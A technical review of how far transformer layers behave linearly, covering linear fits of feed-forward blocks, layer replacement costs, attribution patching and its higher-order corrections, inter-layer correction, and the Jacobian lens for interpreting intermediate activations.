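Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, excludes the residual connection by using ordinary least squares to fit each feed-forward layer's output from its input. The paper computes R² on tokens left out of the fit. The table covers three models with 12 layers each, numbered from 0.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
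| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but layer 1 is almost linear in GPT-2 and mostly nonlinear in Pythia. We therefore cannot tell how linear a trained layer is from the shape of its activation function. Each model's pattern of linearity across layers was nearly the same on encyclopedia articles, a novel and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95, so the choice of text does not explain the differences.

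The fitting method also matters. Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent to imitate layer 1 of GPT-2, and after 3,000 steps it had an R² of 0.25, while the exact solution reaches 0.95. A researcher who relied on a poorly trained linear layer would wrongly conclude that the original was highly nonlinear.

High values can be just as misleading, because R² gives most weight to the entries that vary most. If a fit perfectly predicts an output entry with a variance of 99 but completely misses another with a variance of 1, R² is still 0.99. Similarly, GPT-2's layer 2 has an overall R² of 0.996, but the median R² for individual entries is only 0.16, and a rank-one matrix achieves at least 90% of the fit. Pythia's layer 0 has a lower overall R² of 0.92, but it is close to linear across more of its output. Its median is 0.89, and a comparable fit needs a matrix of rank 376.

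Whole blocks can look much closer to linear. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, subtracts each block's input from its output and reports that a linear fit to the difference has an R² of about 0.95 at every depth of GPT-2, including the middle layers that Whipp found highly nonlinear. One possible reason for the high R² is that Salfati's formula does not subtract the average output before squaring. If an output alternates between 2 and 4, always predicting 3 gives a squared error of 1, while the average squared output is 10. The R² is then 0.9 by Salfati's formula but 0 by the usual one.

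In Mistral 7B, a larger model with 32 blocks, Salfati's score rises from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 in the middle and 0.93 in the last. Salfati suggests that early blocks construct features nonlinearly and late ones refine them almost linearly. The middle values need some caution because the fits used only 8,192 tokens for vectors with 4,096 entries. Without a penalty, a fit with so few tokens would explain about half the variance of pure noise on the tokens used to fit it. Salfati used a penalty, which reduces this effect.

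### What it costs to replace a layer

A more direct test is to put the fitted map into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 40 means the average loss is the same as if the model always split its probability evenly among 40 tokens, one of them correct.

How well a linear map fits a layer is a poor guide to how much perplexity rises when the map replaces that layer. Whipp found that replacing layer 0 of llama-160m raised perplexity by 76, from about 41, even though the map's R² was 0.96. For layer 0 of GPT-2, R² was lower, at 0.79, but the replacement added only 2.6. In two layers of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the map explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, but replacing either layer raised perplexity by at most 5.1.

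Variance is a poor guide because a direction can vary little and still matter for prediction. Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto the 256 of its 768 directions with the highest variance. This preserved about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 145. Keeping only eight directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441.

If performance drops only slightly when a linear substitute replaces a layer, that does not prove the layer is linear either, because the layer may not matter much. We can separate these possibilities by comparing the effects of replacing the layer and removing it. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, did both in Mistral-7B. Their linear substitute for an attention layer reads only the current token, so it cannot bring in information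 from other tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight reasoning tests, on which the original model scored 70.2 per cent.

| Number changed | Attention replaced | Attention removed | Whole blocks replaced | Whole blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 49.4 | 37.3 |

Replacing eight attention layers with linear maps barely lowered the model's score, but removing those layers entirely lowered it by less than one point. The replacement therefore does little harm mostly because the layers contribute little on these tests. The linear maps help more as more layers are replaced. With 16 attention layers replaced, the model scored 58.8, compared with 52.9 when those layers were removed.

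### Why errors build up

Replacing a single block with a linear map can raise perplexity only a little. Salfati replaced the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map that had 6.3 million parameters instead of 218 million, and perplexity rose by 1.71 from about 11. But when Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151.

Salfati gives two reasons. The residual connections carry each block's error forward, so the errors add up. These errors also change the inputs to later blocks, and a linear fit is only good for inputs like those used to make it. The line 2x − 0.5 from the worked example fits well between 0 and 2, but at x = 3 it gives 5.5 while the network gives 7. A high R² for each block, measured in the intact model, therefore does not imply that a model made of the linear fits would work.

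Fitting one map across several blocks avoids part of the problem. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) remove the run of consecutive blocks across which the vectors change direction least, and fit a single matrix to compensate. When they compressed Llama 2 7B by 25% this way, its average score on ten tests fell only from 45.3 to 41.9, without any retraining.

That average understates the damage. It includes one test with three possible answers on which the model scored 33.0%, no better than guessing, both before and after. Its score fell from 71.3% to 59.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and from 41.6% to 25.2% on a test of Chinese idioms. Multiple-choice accuracy is also less sensitive to damage than perplexity, because the model only has to rank the right answer first.

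Fine-tuning after each replacement can make linear layers look better still. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced five middle feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps, briefly training the rest of the model after each replacement. The final model had the same perplexity as the original. With four layers replaced and more training, perplexity was 10.2% lower than the original model's. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear layers had been "actively harmful".

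Balogh's control weakens this conclusion. Fine-tuning the unaltered model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, while continued training of the linear version lowered it by 13.5%. Only a version that could still use the nonlinear layers beat the control, with a 17.3% reduction. In a similar check on layer 1 of GPT-2, Whipp found that a fine-tuned linear replacement brought perplexity 6.9 below the original model's, but fine-tuning the original layer brought it 20.7 below. Most of the apparent gain from linear layers thus seems to come from training on text similar to the test data.

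### When the average hides the computation

Balogh found that replacing any one feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Large with a linear approximation, without fine-tuning, raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% for layer 10 to 513% for layer 0. Even a replacement that raises perplexity only slightly does not affect all tokens equally. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in loss was 0.003, but for one token in twenty it was at least 0.45, which cuts the probability of the correct token by more than a third.

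Whether a token needs the nonlinear layer depends on its context, so a fixed list of tokens does not reliably show where the layer is needed. Balogh found 221 tokens for which the linear map hurt performance on average, then looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared there, the linear map still hurt performance for only 47, and it outperformed the original layer for 40. The need for nonlinearity is hard to predict even from the layer's full input. Balogh's classifiers scored between 0.54 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

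Rare nonlinear events barely affect R². Suppose a layer is linear except for one unit, which switches on for one token in a thousand and then writes a vector three times as long as the layer's typical output. The unit adds only about 0.9% to the variance, so R² can still be 0.99. If the unit detects, for example, "not" before an adjective, the linear fit will be accurate on almost every token but wrong where the meaning depends on that unit. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a similar pattern in OPT-1.3B, where some layers had small errors on most tokens and very large ones on a few.

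*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) examines what a linear fit leaves out. Yoo fitted a separate matrix around each token's vector, using 64 similar vectors, instead of one matrix per layer. Since the vectors have at least 512 entries, a matrix can fit 64 of them exactly whatever the layer does, so the method tests whether similar tokens change in similar ways. The predicted changes pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones. Yoo then replaced the layer's real output with the prediction and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

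Larger errors in the linear fit went with larger changes in the output, with a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo infers that the important computation is concentrated in the part the fit misses. The correlation alone does not show this, because a larger random disturbance would probably also change the output more. A fairer test would compare the missing part with random vectors of the same length. The missing part also includes information from other tokens, so it does not measure nonlinearity alone.

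Whipp gives more specific evidence that a small remainder can matter. Adding a few products of pairs of inputs to the linear map for layer 0 of llama-160m raised R² by only 0.002 but cut the resulting increase in perplexity from 76 to 43. In most other layers such products helped little, so the remainder is usually something more complicated.

Interpretability researchers can use the linear fit without assuming that it is the whole story. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a matrix to a transcoder, the substitute layer used in attribution graphs, so that it computes

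W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

TopK keeps only the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The matrix W_skip models the linear part of the layer, and the sparse features model the rest. Adding W_skip made the substitute more accurate without making its features harder to interpret.

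## How far can a first-order approximation be trusted?

A fitted linear map averages over many inputs, so it may describe none of them well. The Jacobian, by contrast, describes a network accurately at one input x, but the estimate f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ may fail once the change δ is large enough. We cannot determine how large that is from the Jacobian alone.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly to people, to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is enough to cause these errors. Early explanations had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

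If a linear function has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.1, shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output will raise it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. If the same shifts have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by only about 0.03. The worst-case change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical random change grows only with the square root of that number. An image has thousands of pixels, so shifts that are invisible in each pixel can add up to a large change in a classifier's scores.

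This explanation suggests a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓ loss).

For a linear classifier that separates two classes, the fast gradient sign method gives exactly the worst possible change of a given size. It raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The attack also worked on nonlinear networks. When it changed pixels by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on such examples reduced its error rate on them to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, as one would expect if the effects of random shifts mostly cancel.

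The attack's success is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because the method uses only the signs of the gradient and can work even if the first-order estimate of the change in loss is far off. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the explanation more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Their algorithm follows a straight line through the input space of a ReLU network and calculates exactly where units switch on or off, which splits the line into pieces on which the network is affine. They found that adversarial images lay in different linear regions from the originals, and that the networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in random directions.

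Crossing into another region would not by itself refute the linear explanation, because neighbouring regions can have similar matrices. The comparison with random directions is harder to reconcile with that explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues had also expected that resisting attacks would require more nonlinearity, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found much less nonlinearity in networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks robust. The calculation with 1,000 inputs still shows that adversarial examples can exist without any nonlinearity, but not that linearity is their main cause in deep networks.

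### Estimating the effect of a patch

Interpretability researchers apply the same approximation to activations inside a network. Suppose a language model reads "City: Barcelona, Country:" and should continue with "Spain". To find out which components matter, one can run the model again with a single activation replaced by its value from the same prompt about Beijing. This is activation patching. If a is the original activation, a + δ is the replacement, and M is a score such as the log-probability of "Spain", the effect is

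Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Each replacement needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect from the gradient instead:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute a first-order estimate of the effect of patching each activation. Researchers can then check the largest estimates by actually patching those activations. They will find components whose effects the gradient overestimated, but miss those whose estimates were wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrate on these false negatives.

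### When attention is saturated

The softmax is a common cause of false negatives. If a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by g, the higher-scoring token's attention weight is σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). With a gap of 8, the weight is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.000335, so the gradient predicts that closing the gap will lower the weight by 8 × 0.000335, or about 0.003. But equal scores give each token a weight of 0.5, so the weight actually falls by 0.50, almost 190 times the prediction.

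Starting from equal scores produces the opposite error, an overestimate. The slope there is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that opening a gap of 8 will raise the weight by 2. The true rise is again 0.50, and no attention weight can exceed 1. The estimate for a component can therefore depend heavily on which of the two prompts is used to compute the gradient.

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, corrects this by recomputing the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and multiplying the change in the attention weights by the gradient of M with respect to those weights. If M changes by 3 for each unit of attention that moves between the two tokens, the corrected estimate is 3 × 0.50 = 1.5, whereas ordinary attribution patching gives 0.008. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B,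 many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys whose replacement substantially changed the attention weights, and this correction accounted for most of the improvement.

### Effects that cancel

An activation can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

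To prevent this, AtP* also includes a procedure called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer's output, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats this for each layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the indirect effect in a 12-layer model passes through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the activation's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.1/11 = 0.1. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks unimportant.

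The evidence that cancellation causes such errors in real models is suggestive but limited. Kramár and colleagues compared the direct and total effects for the three most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected among the neurons of Pythia-12B. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total for one neuron and 12.2 times for another, which fits the explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so only cancellation between indirect paths could explain its error. Averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less useful, because paths that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

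With either repair, the method can still miss important components. As a statistical check, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components with low estimated effects. If one of these components had a large effect, the groups containing it would, on average, have different effects from the groups without it. Testing enough groups can therefore put an upper limit on the effect of any missed component.

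### Is normalisation to blame?

Normalisation was another suspected source of error, because its derivative is zero along the vector's own direction. Replacing (3, 4) with (−3, −4) reverses the normalised vector, but the first-order estimate of the change is zero.

But Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in their version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. They used 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, and patched the whole residual vector before each block, where attribution patching works especially badly in models with LayerNorm. The error was larger than in the fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm, by an average of 0.026 across layers with a standard deviation of 0.082.

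Attention and the activation functions are therefore the main sources of error in this test. The test covered only one kind of prompt and large changes to the residual stream, so LayerNorm could matter more for smaller components.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error to the layers after the patched component. A Taylor expansion gives

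Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the patched activation. H measures how quickly the gradient changes as the activation moves, and it includes the response of every later layer.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is a poor substitute for the curvature of the whole remaining network. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three families of models, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A simpler correction that used only the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

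H can be very large, but one can compute δᵀHδ without writing it out. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ gives the vector Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ is δᵀHδ. For each component, the corrected estimate takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, whereas ordinary attribution patching covers all components in one pass.

To decide where the correction is worth the extra computation, Zhang and Wang use a reliability score, |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|), which is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order term. A score well below 1 suggests that the first-order estimate is sound. One attention head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated tokens had a score of 1.32. Its true effect was the seventh largest, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

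The score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with an error above 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Correcting only the flagged components can still save a lot of computation. On one task in GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

### One step or several

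For the saturated softmax, the reliability score is 4, which is a clear warning. But the second-order term is no more than a small improvement, because the curvature at a gap of 8 is almost as small as the slope. Splitting the change into several steps and recomputing the derivatives before each one works much better:

| Estimate for closing a gap of 8 | Fall in attention weight |
|---|---|
| One first-order step | 0.003 |
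| One second-order step | 0.013 |
| Four first-order steps | 0.25 |
| Four second-order steps | 0.45 |
| True value | 0.50 |

Adding a second-order term can also make the estimate worse. If the gap falls from 2 to −6, the attention weight falls by 0.88. The first-order estimate of 0.84 happens to be close, but adding the second-order term changes it to 3.40, which is impossible because the weight must stay between 0 and 1.

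Zhang and Wang found both patterns in real models. They also compared their method with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the original activation and its replacement, then multiplies the average by δ. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the same kind that Baroni and colleagues used, and the fact task is to predict the next word of a factual statement.

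| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too slow |

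Five steps nearly eliminated the error on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, one second-order step more than doubled the error, and five steps left it only slightly below its starting value. On factual prompts, one step removed at most a sixth of the error in any model tested. The second-order term therefore cannot be the dominant source of error on those prompts, although the paper describes it as dominant in general.

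In Pythia-410M, integrated gradients still had an error of 18.8% with about 40 points, no better than with ten. This is puzzling because, for a smooth function, adding up the gradient over shorter and shorter steps must eventually give the true change. Either the score changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or some of the measured error does not come from the approximation.

The number and placement of the points where the gradient is sampled can greatly affect the result. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant on each linear piece, so Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute integrated gradients exactly. In three image classifiers, the usual sampled version differed from the exact one by 25–45%. The network from the worked example, with slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 3 beyond it, shows why. Its output rises by 4 between 0 and 2. Sampling the slope at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 gives an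 average of 1.8 and an estimated rise of 3.6, because three of the five points fall below the bend. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was more accurate with fewer samples.

Zhang and Wang did not compare their second-order correction with AtP*, which handles queries, keys and values as separate components. AtP* recomputes the softmax, which removes the error from the step immediately after a query or key, however large the change, but it still approximates everything after that step linearly. The second-order correction covers the whole rest of the network, but only for moderate changes.

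### Adding higher orders

The Taylor expansion can continue to third order and beyond. Mathematicians call a function's expansion at a point, up to a chosen order, its jet. The first-order jet is the linear approximation, and each further order adds information about how the derivatives change.

Adding terms does not always improve the estimate. When the gap closes from 8 to 0, the attention weight falls by 0.50, but the third-order estimate of the fall is 0.04, the fifth-order 0.19 and the tenth-order 0.74. The estimates settle on 0.50 only after many more terms. If the gap starts at g, the series converges only for changes smaller than √(g² + π²), which is 8.6 for a gap of 8 and 3.7 for a gap of 2. For larger changes, the error eventually grows without limit as terms are added. This is why the second-order estimate was so far off when the gap fell from 2 to −6.

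ReLU has the opposite problem, because all its derivatives beyond the first are zero on each side of its kink. An expansion at one point therefore contains no information about the kink. Several short steps can work for both functions, because each step uses derivatives from a new point. Zhang and Wang report that a third-order expansion also failed on the name task in Pythia-410M, where the single second-order step had overshot, but worked on tasks with smaller changes in activation.

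### How large a change one layer tolerates

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured how far a first-order approximation holds for single transformer layers. They had noticed that a layer's output often points partly opposite to the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers. This pattern appeared in five of the seven model families they examined and developed during training.

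One study added a multiple α of the previous layer's output to a layer's input and compared the true change in the layer's output with the change its Jacobian predicted. For α between −0.1 and 0.1, the error was about 5% of the true change. The study checked 46 Jacobians, all from cases where the layer opposed the one before it. It tested only one direction of change and one layer at a time, so it does not establish the same accuracy for other directions or for changes that pass through many layers.

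Patrawala and colleagues then averaged each Jacobian with its transpose and examined the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer responds to a small addition in that direction by subtracting the same amount. Many of the directions that contributed most to the previous layer's output had eigenvalues close to −1. A smaller group had eigenvalues around 0.5, which means that the layer reinforces them. They interpret this to mean that each layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context.

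That interpretation concerns the whole of the previous layer's output, which is at least ten times as large as the changes for which they report the 5% error. Another experiment partly addresses this difference in size. As they varied α from −1, which removes the previous layer's output, to 1, which doubles it, the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs changed almost linearly. This supports the idea that the layer adjusts to the previous layer's output. But the angle between the outputs is not enough to confirm that the Jacobian correctly identifies which directions the layer removes.

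### Plateaus and steering strength

When Patrawala and colleagues amplified the previous layer's output much further, the correction began to weaken. They suggest, but did not test, that this may help explain why steering a model by adding a feature's direction sometimes requires up to ten times the feature's highest normal value. If a layer cancelled every addition in full, as an eigenvalue of −1 implies, steering along that direction would never work. If it can cancel at most 2 units, adding 1 unit has no effect but adding 10 leaves 8. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged, which one could find from its Jacobian.

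The stable regions in the residual stream limit first-order estimates in a similar way. Inside such a region the output hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero. An estimate based on that gradient can be accurate for small changes, but it predicts that steering will have little effect at any strength, so it doesn't show the strength at which steering starts to work. Near the boundary the gradient is large, and the estimate predicts that the output will keep changing rapidly, although the output soon levels off again.

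### Do larger models behave more linearly?

A linear model can still be a good guide to where a small intervention will have the most effect. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* tested this on ten text-classification tasks, including sentiment and toxicity. For each task, the study added a small vector at one layer, along the direction that separates the two classes, and measured how far the final activation moved along its own class-separating direction. It then compared the results with predictions from a 32-dimensional linear model, built from the layers' Jacobians with the other tokens' activations held fixed.

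Averaged across layers, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.77 in GPT-2 small, 0.81 in GPT-2 medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 large. The larger the model, the better 32 dimensions described its response. This may be because larger models have more redundancy, which makes their Jacobians more stable from prompt to prompt, but the study did not test this explanation.

The main experiments added vectors of length 0.1, a tiny fraction of the length of a typical residual vector. Any smooth network is close to linear for small enough changes, so the result does not show that larger models stay linear over larger ones. The more surprising finding is that so few dimensions are enough. Correlations also don't measure overall scale, so predictions could be twice the correct size at every layer and still have a correlation of 1. All three models belong to one family, and the improvement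 varied across tasks.

In a practical test with larger changes, the study used the linear model to set only the relative steering strengths across the layers of GPT-2 large. It found the overall strength by running the full network and increasing the strength until the output had shifted by a chosen amount. Steering equally at every layer generally needed more energy (the sum of the squared strengths) than this method, often two to five times as much. Steering only at the last layer frequently needed at least ten times as much.

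## What does a Jacobian averaged over many texts measure?

A Jacobian describes how a network responds to small changes around one input, and it changes from text to text. Averaging the Jacobians from many texts gives one fixed matrix, which researchers use to translate the activations in a model's middle layers into words.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest translation, the logit lens, uses no such matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W_U to the residual stream's vector h at a middle layer, as if no layers remained. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers often use different directions for the same information, so their readout is mostly meaningless.

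The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) first applies an affine map Ah + b. Each layer has its own map, trained so that the resulting next-token probabilities match the model's own.

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) used derivatives to build an affine map for a relation such as "plays the instrument". The map takes the model's vector for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", to its vector for the answer, "trumpet". They used the Jacobian at each of a few examples to make a first-order estimate of the answer vector, then averaged the estimates to get one map for the relation. These maps reproduce the model's answers well for some relations but not for others.

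Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, extended the idea from a single relation to everything a model might say. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses one matrix per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

The derivative measures how a small change to the middle-layer vector at position t would change the final vector at the same position or a later one. J is the average of this derivative, taken by default over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The readout for an activation h is softmax(W_U norm(Jh)), which becomes the logit lens if J is the identity matrix.

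Each token also has a direction in the middle layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of W_U J. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that averaging the gradients of a token's score over many contexts gives the gradient of its average score. To first order, adding a token's J-lens vector therefore raises that token's average score across contexts more than adding any other vector of the same length.

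Unlike an ordinary first-order estimate, the readout multiplies J by a whole activation instead of a small change, and it leaves out the constant term, which the map of Hernandez and colleagues includes. The scores therefore rank words by how strongly the activation would promote them on average, rather than predicting the model's output on the current text.

### Three readouts compared

On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars and then recall its colour. As depth increased, the J-lens readout showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but before 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards, which mostly hid the intermediate step.

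The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best of the three at every depth, and the J-lens predicted it worst through most of the network. In early layers, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from the constant b, which is the same for every activation. However, the J-lens was the most reliable at recovering the intermediate concept on six sets of prompts where that concept was known. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens's vector for the concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's vector for it.

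Anthropic invited several outside commentaries on its research. In one of them, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later tokens, because versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well come up later.

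*J-Space* (2026) gives a small independent example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

### Swapping one concept for another

A readout can contain a word that doesn't affect the model's answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained and swapped the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". They left everything else unchanged. When they ran the remaining layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

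This test takes only the directions from J, and the real network determines what happens next, so the test does not depend on whether J approximates those layers well.

On 50 two-step questions, the swap changed the most likely answer to the one implied by the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers' own vectors, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" vector already contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps would be expected to start working at the same depth. Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but found that the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so this control may be less conclusive in other models.

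The same vectors can also affect answers to different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were weakly present in the readout before the swap. Swaps of number words failed especially often, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because its directions for them differ from the J-lens vectors.

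To test whether the J-lens directions matter more than others, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from relevant prompts. They split each vector into two parts. The first was the closest match they could build by adding 16 or 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The second part was the remainder.

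In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the other, the model answered a two-step question, and a swap succeeded if the answer implied by the new concept became the most likely one.

| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Original J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
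| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space content held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming test and about 10–15% in the other test. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector affects the answer mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

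The naming result is partly built into the method, since the J-lens vectors are the directions that most promote saying particular words. The two-step result is more informative, because the word the model has to say differs from the swapped concept. In the naming test, the remainder was originally about 3.6 times as long as the other part. Gurnee and colleagues rescaled both to the same length, so the test compares their influence per unit of length. But in a related test with varying strengths, the remainder had little effect even when it was made several times stronger.

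Another experiment removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. In its strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed.

### How averaging can erase an effect

Suppose an activation is a single number h, and the output is h in half of all contexts and −h in the other half. The Jacobian is +1 in the first half and −1 in the second, so its average is 0. If h = 3, the output is 3 or −3, but the averaged Jacobian gives 0 in both cases, even though h determines the size of the output and the context determines only its sign.

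If the Jacobian is +1 in three-quarters of contexts instead, the average is 0.5, and the averaged matrix gives an output of 1.5 in every context. This is half the correct output in most contexts and has the wrong sign in the rest. More data would make the average more precise but would not correct either error.

An average of larger matrices can also look unlike any of them. Suppose one Jacobian stretches a first direction by 1 and a second by 0.1, and another does the reverse. Each stretches one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average stretches both by 0.55. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in each of four open language models. In a two-dimensional plot of the leading singular values, the average lay visibly apart from the individual matrices.

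They also worked out which directions survive averaging. If v is a direction of length 1, then the length of Jv is the product of three quantities:

- the average size of the effect of v, over contexts and later positions
- lag coherence, the share that remains after averaging over positions within each context
- context coherence, the share of this that remains after averaging over contexts

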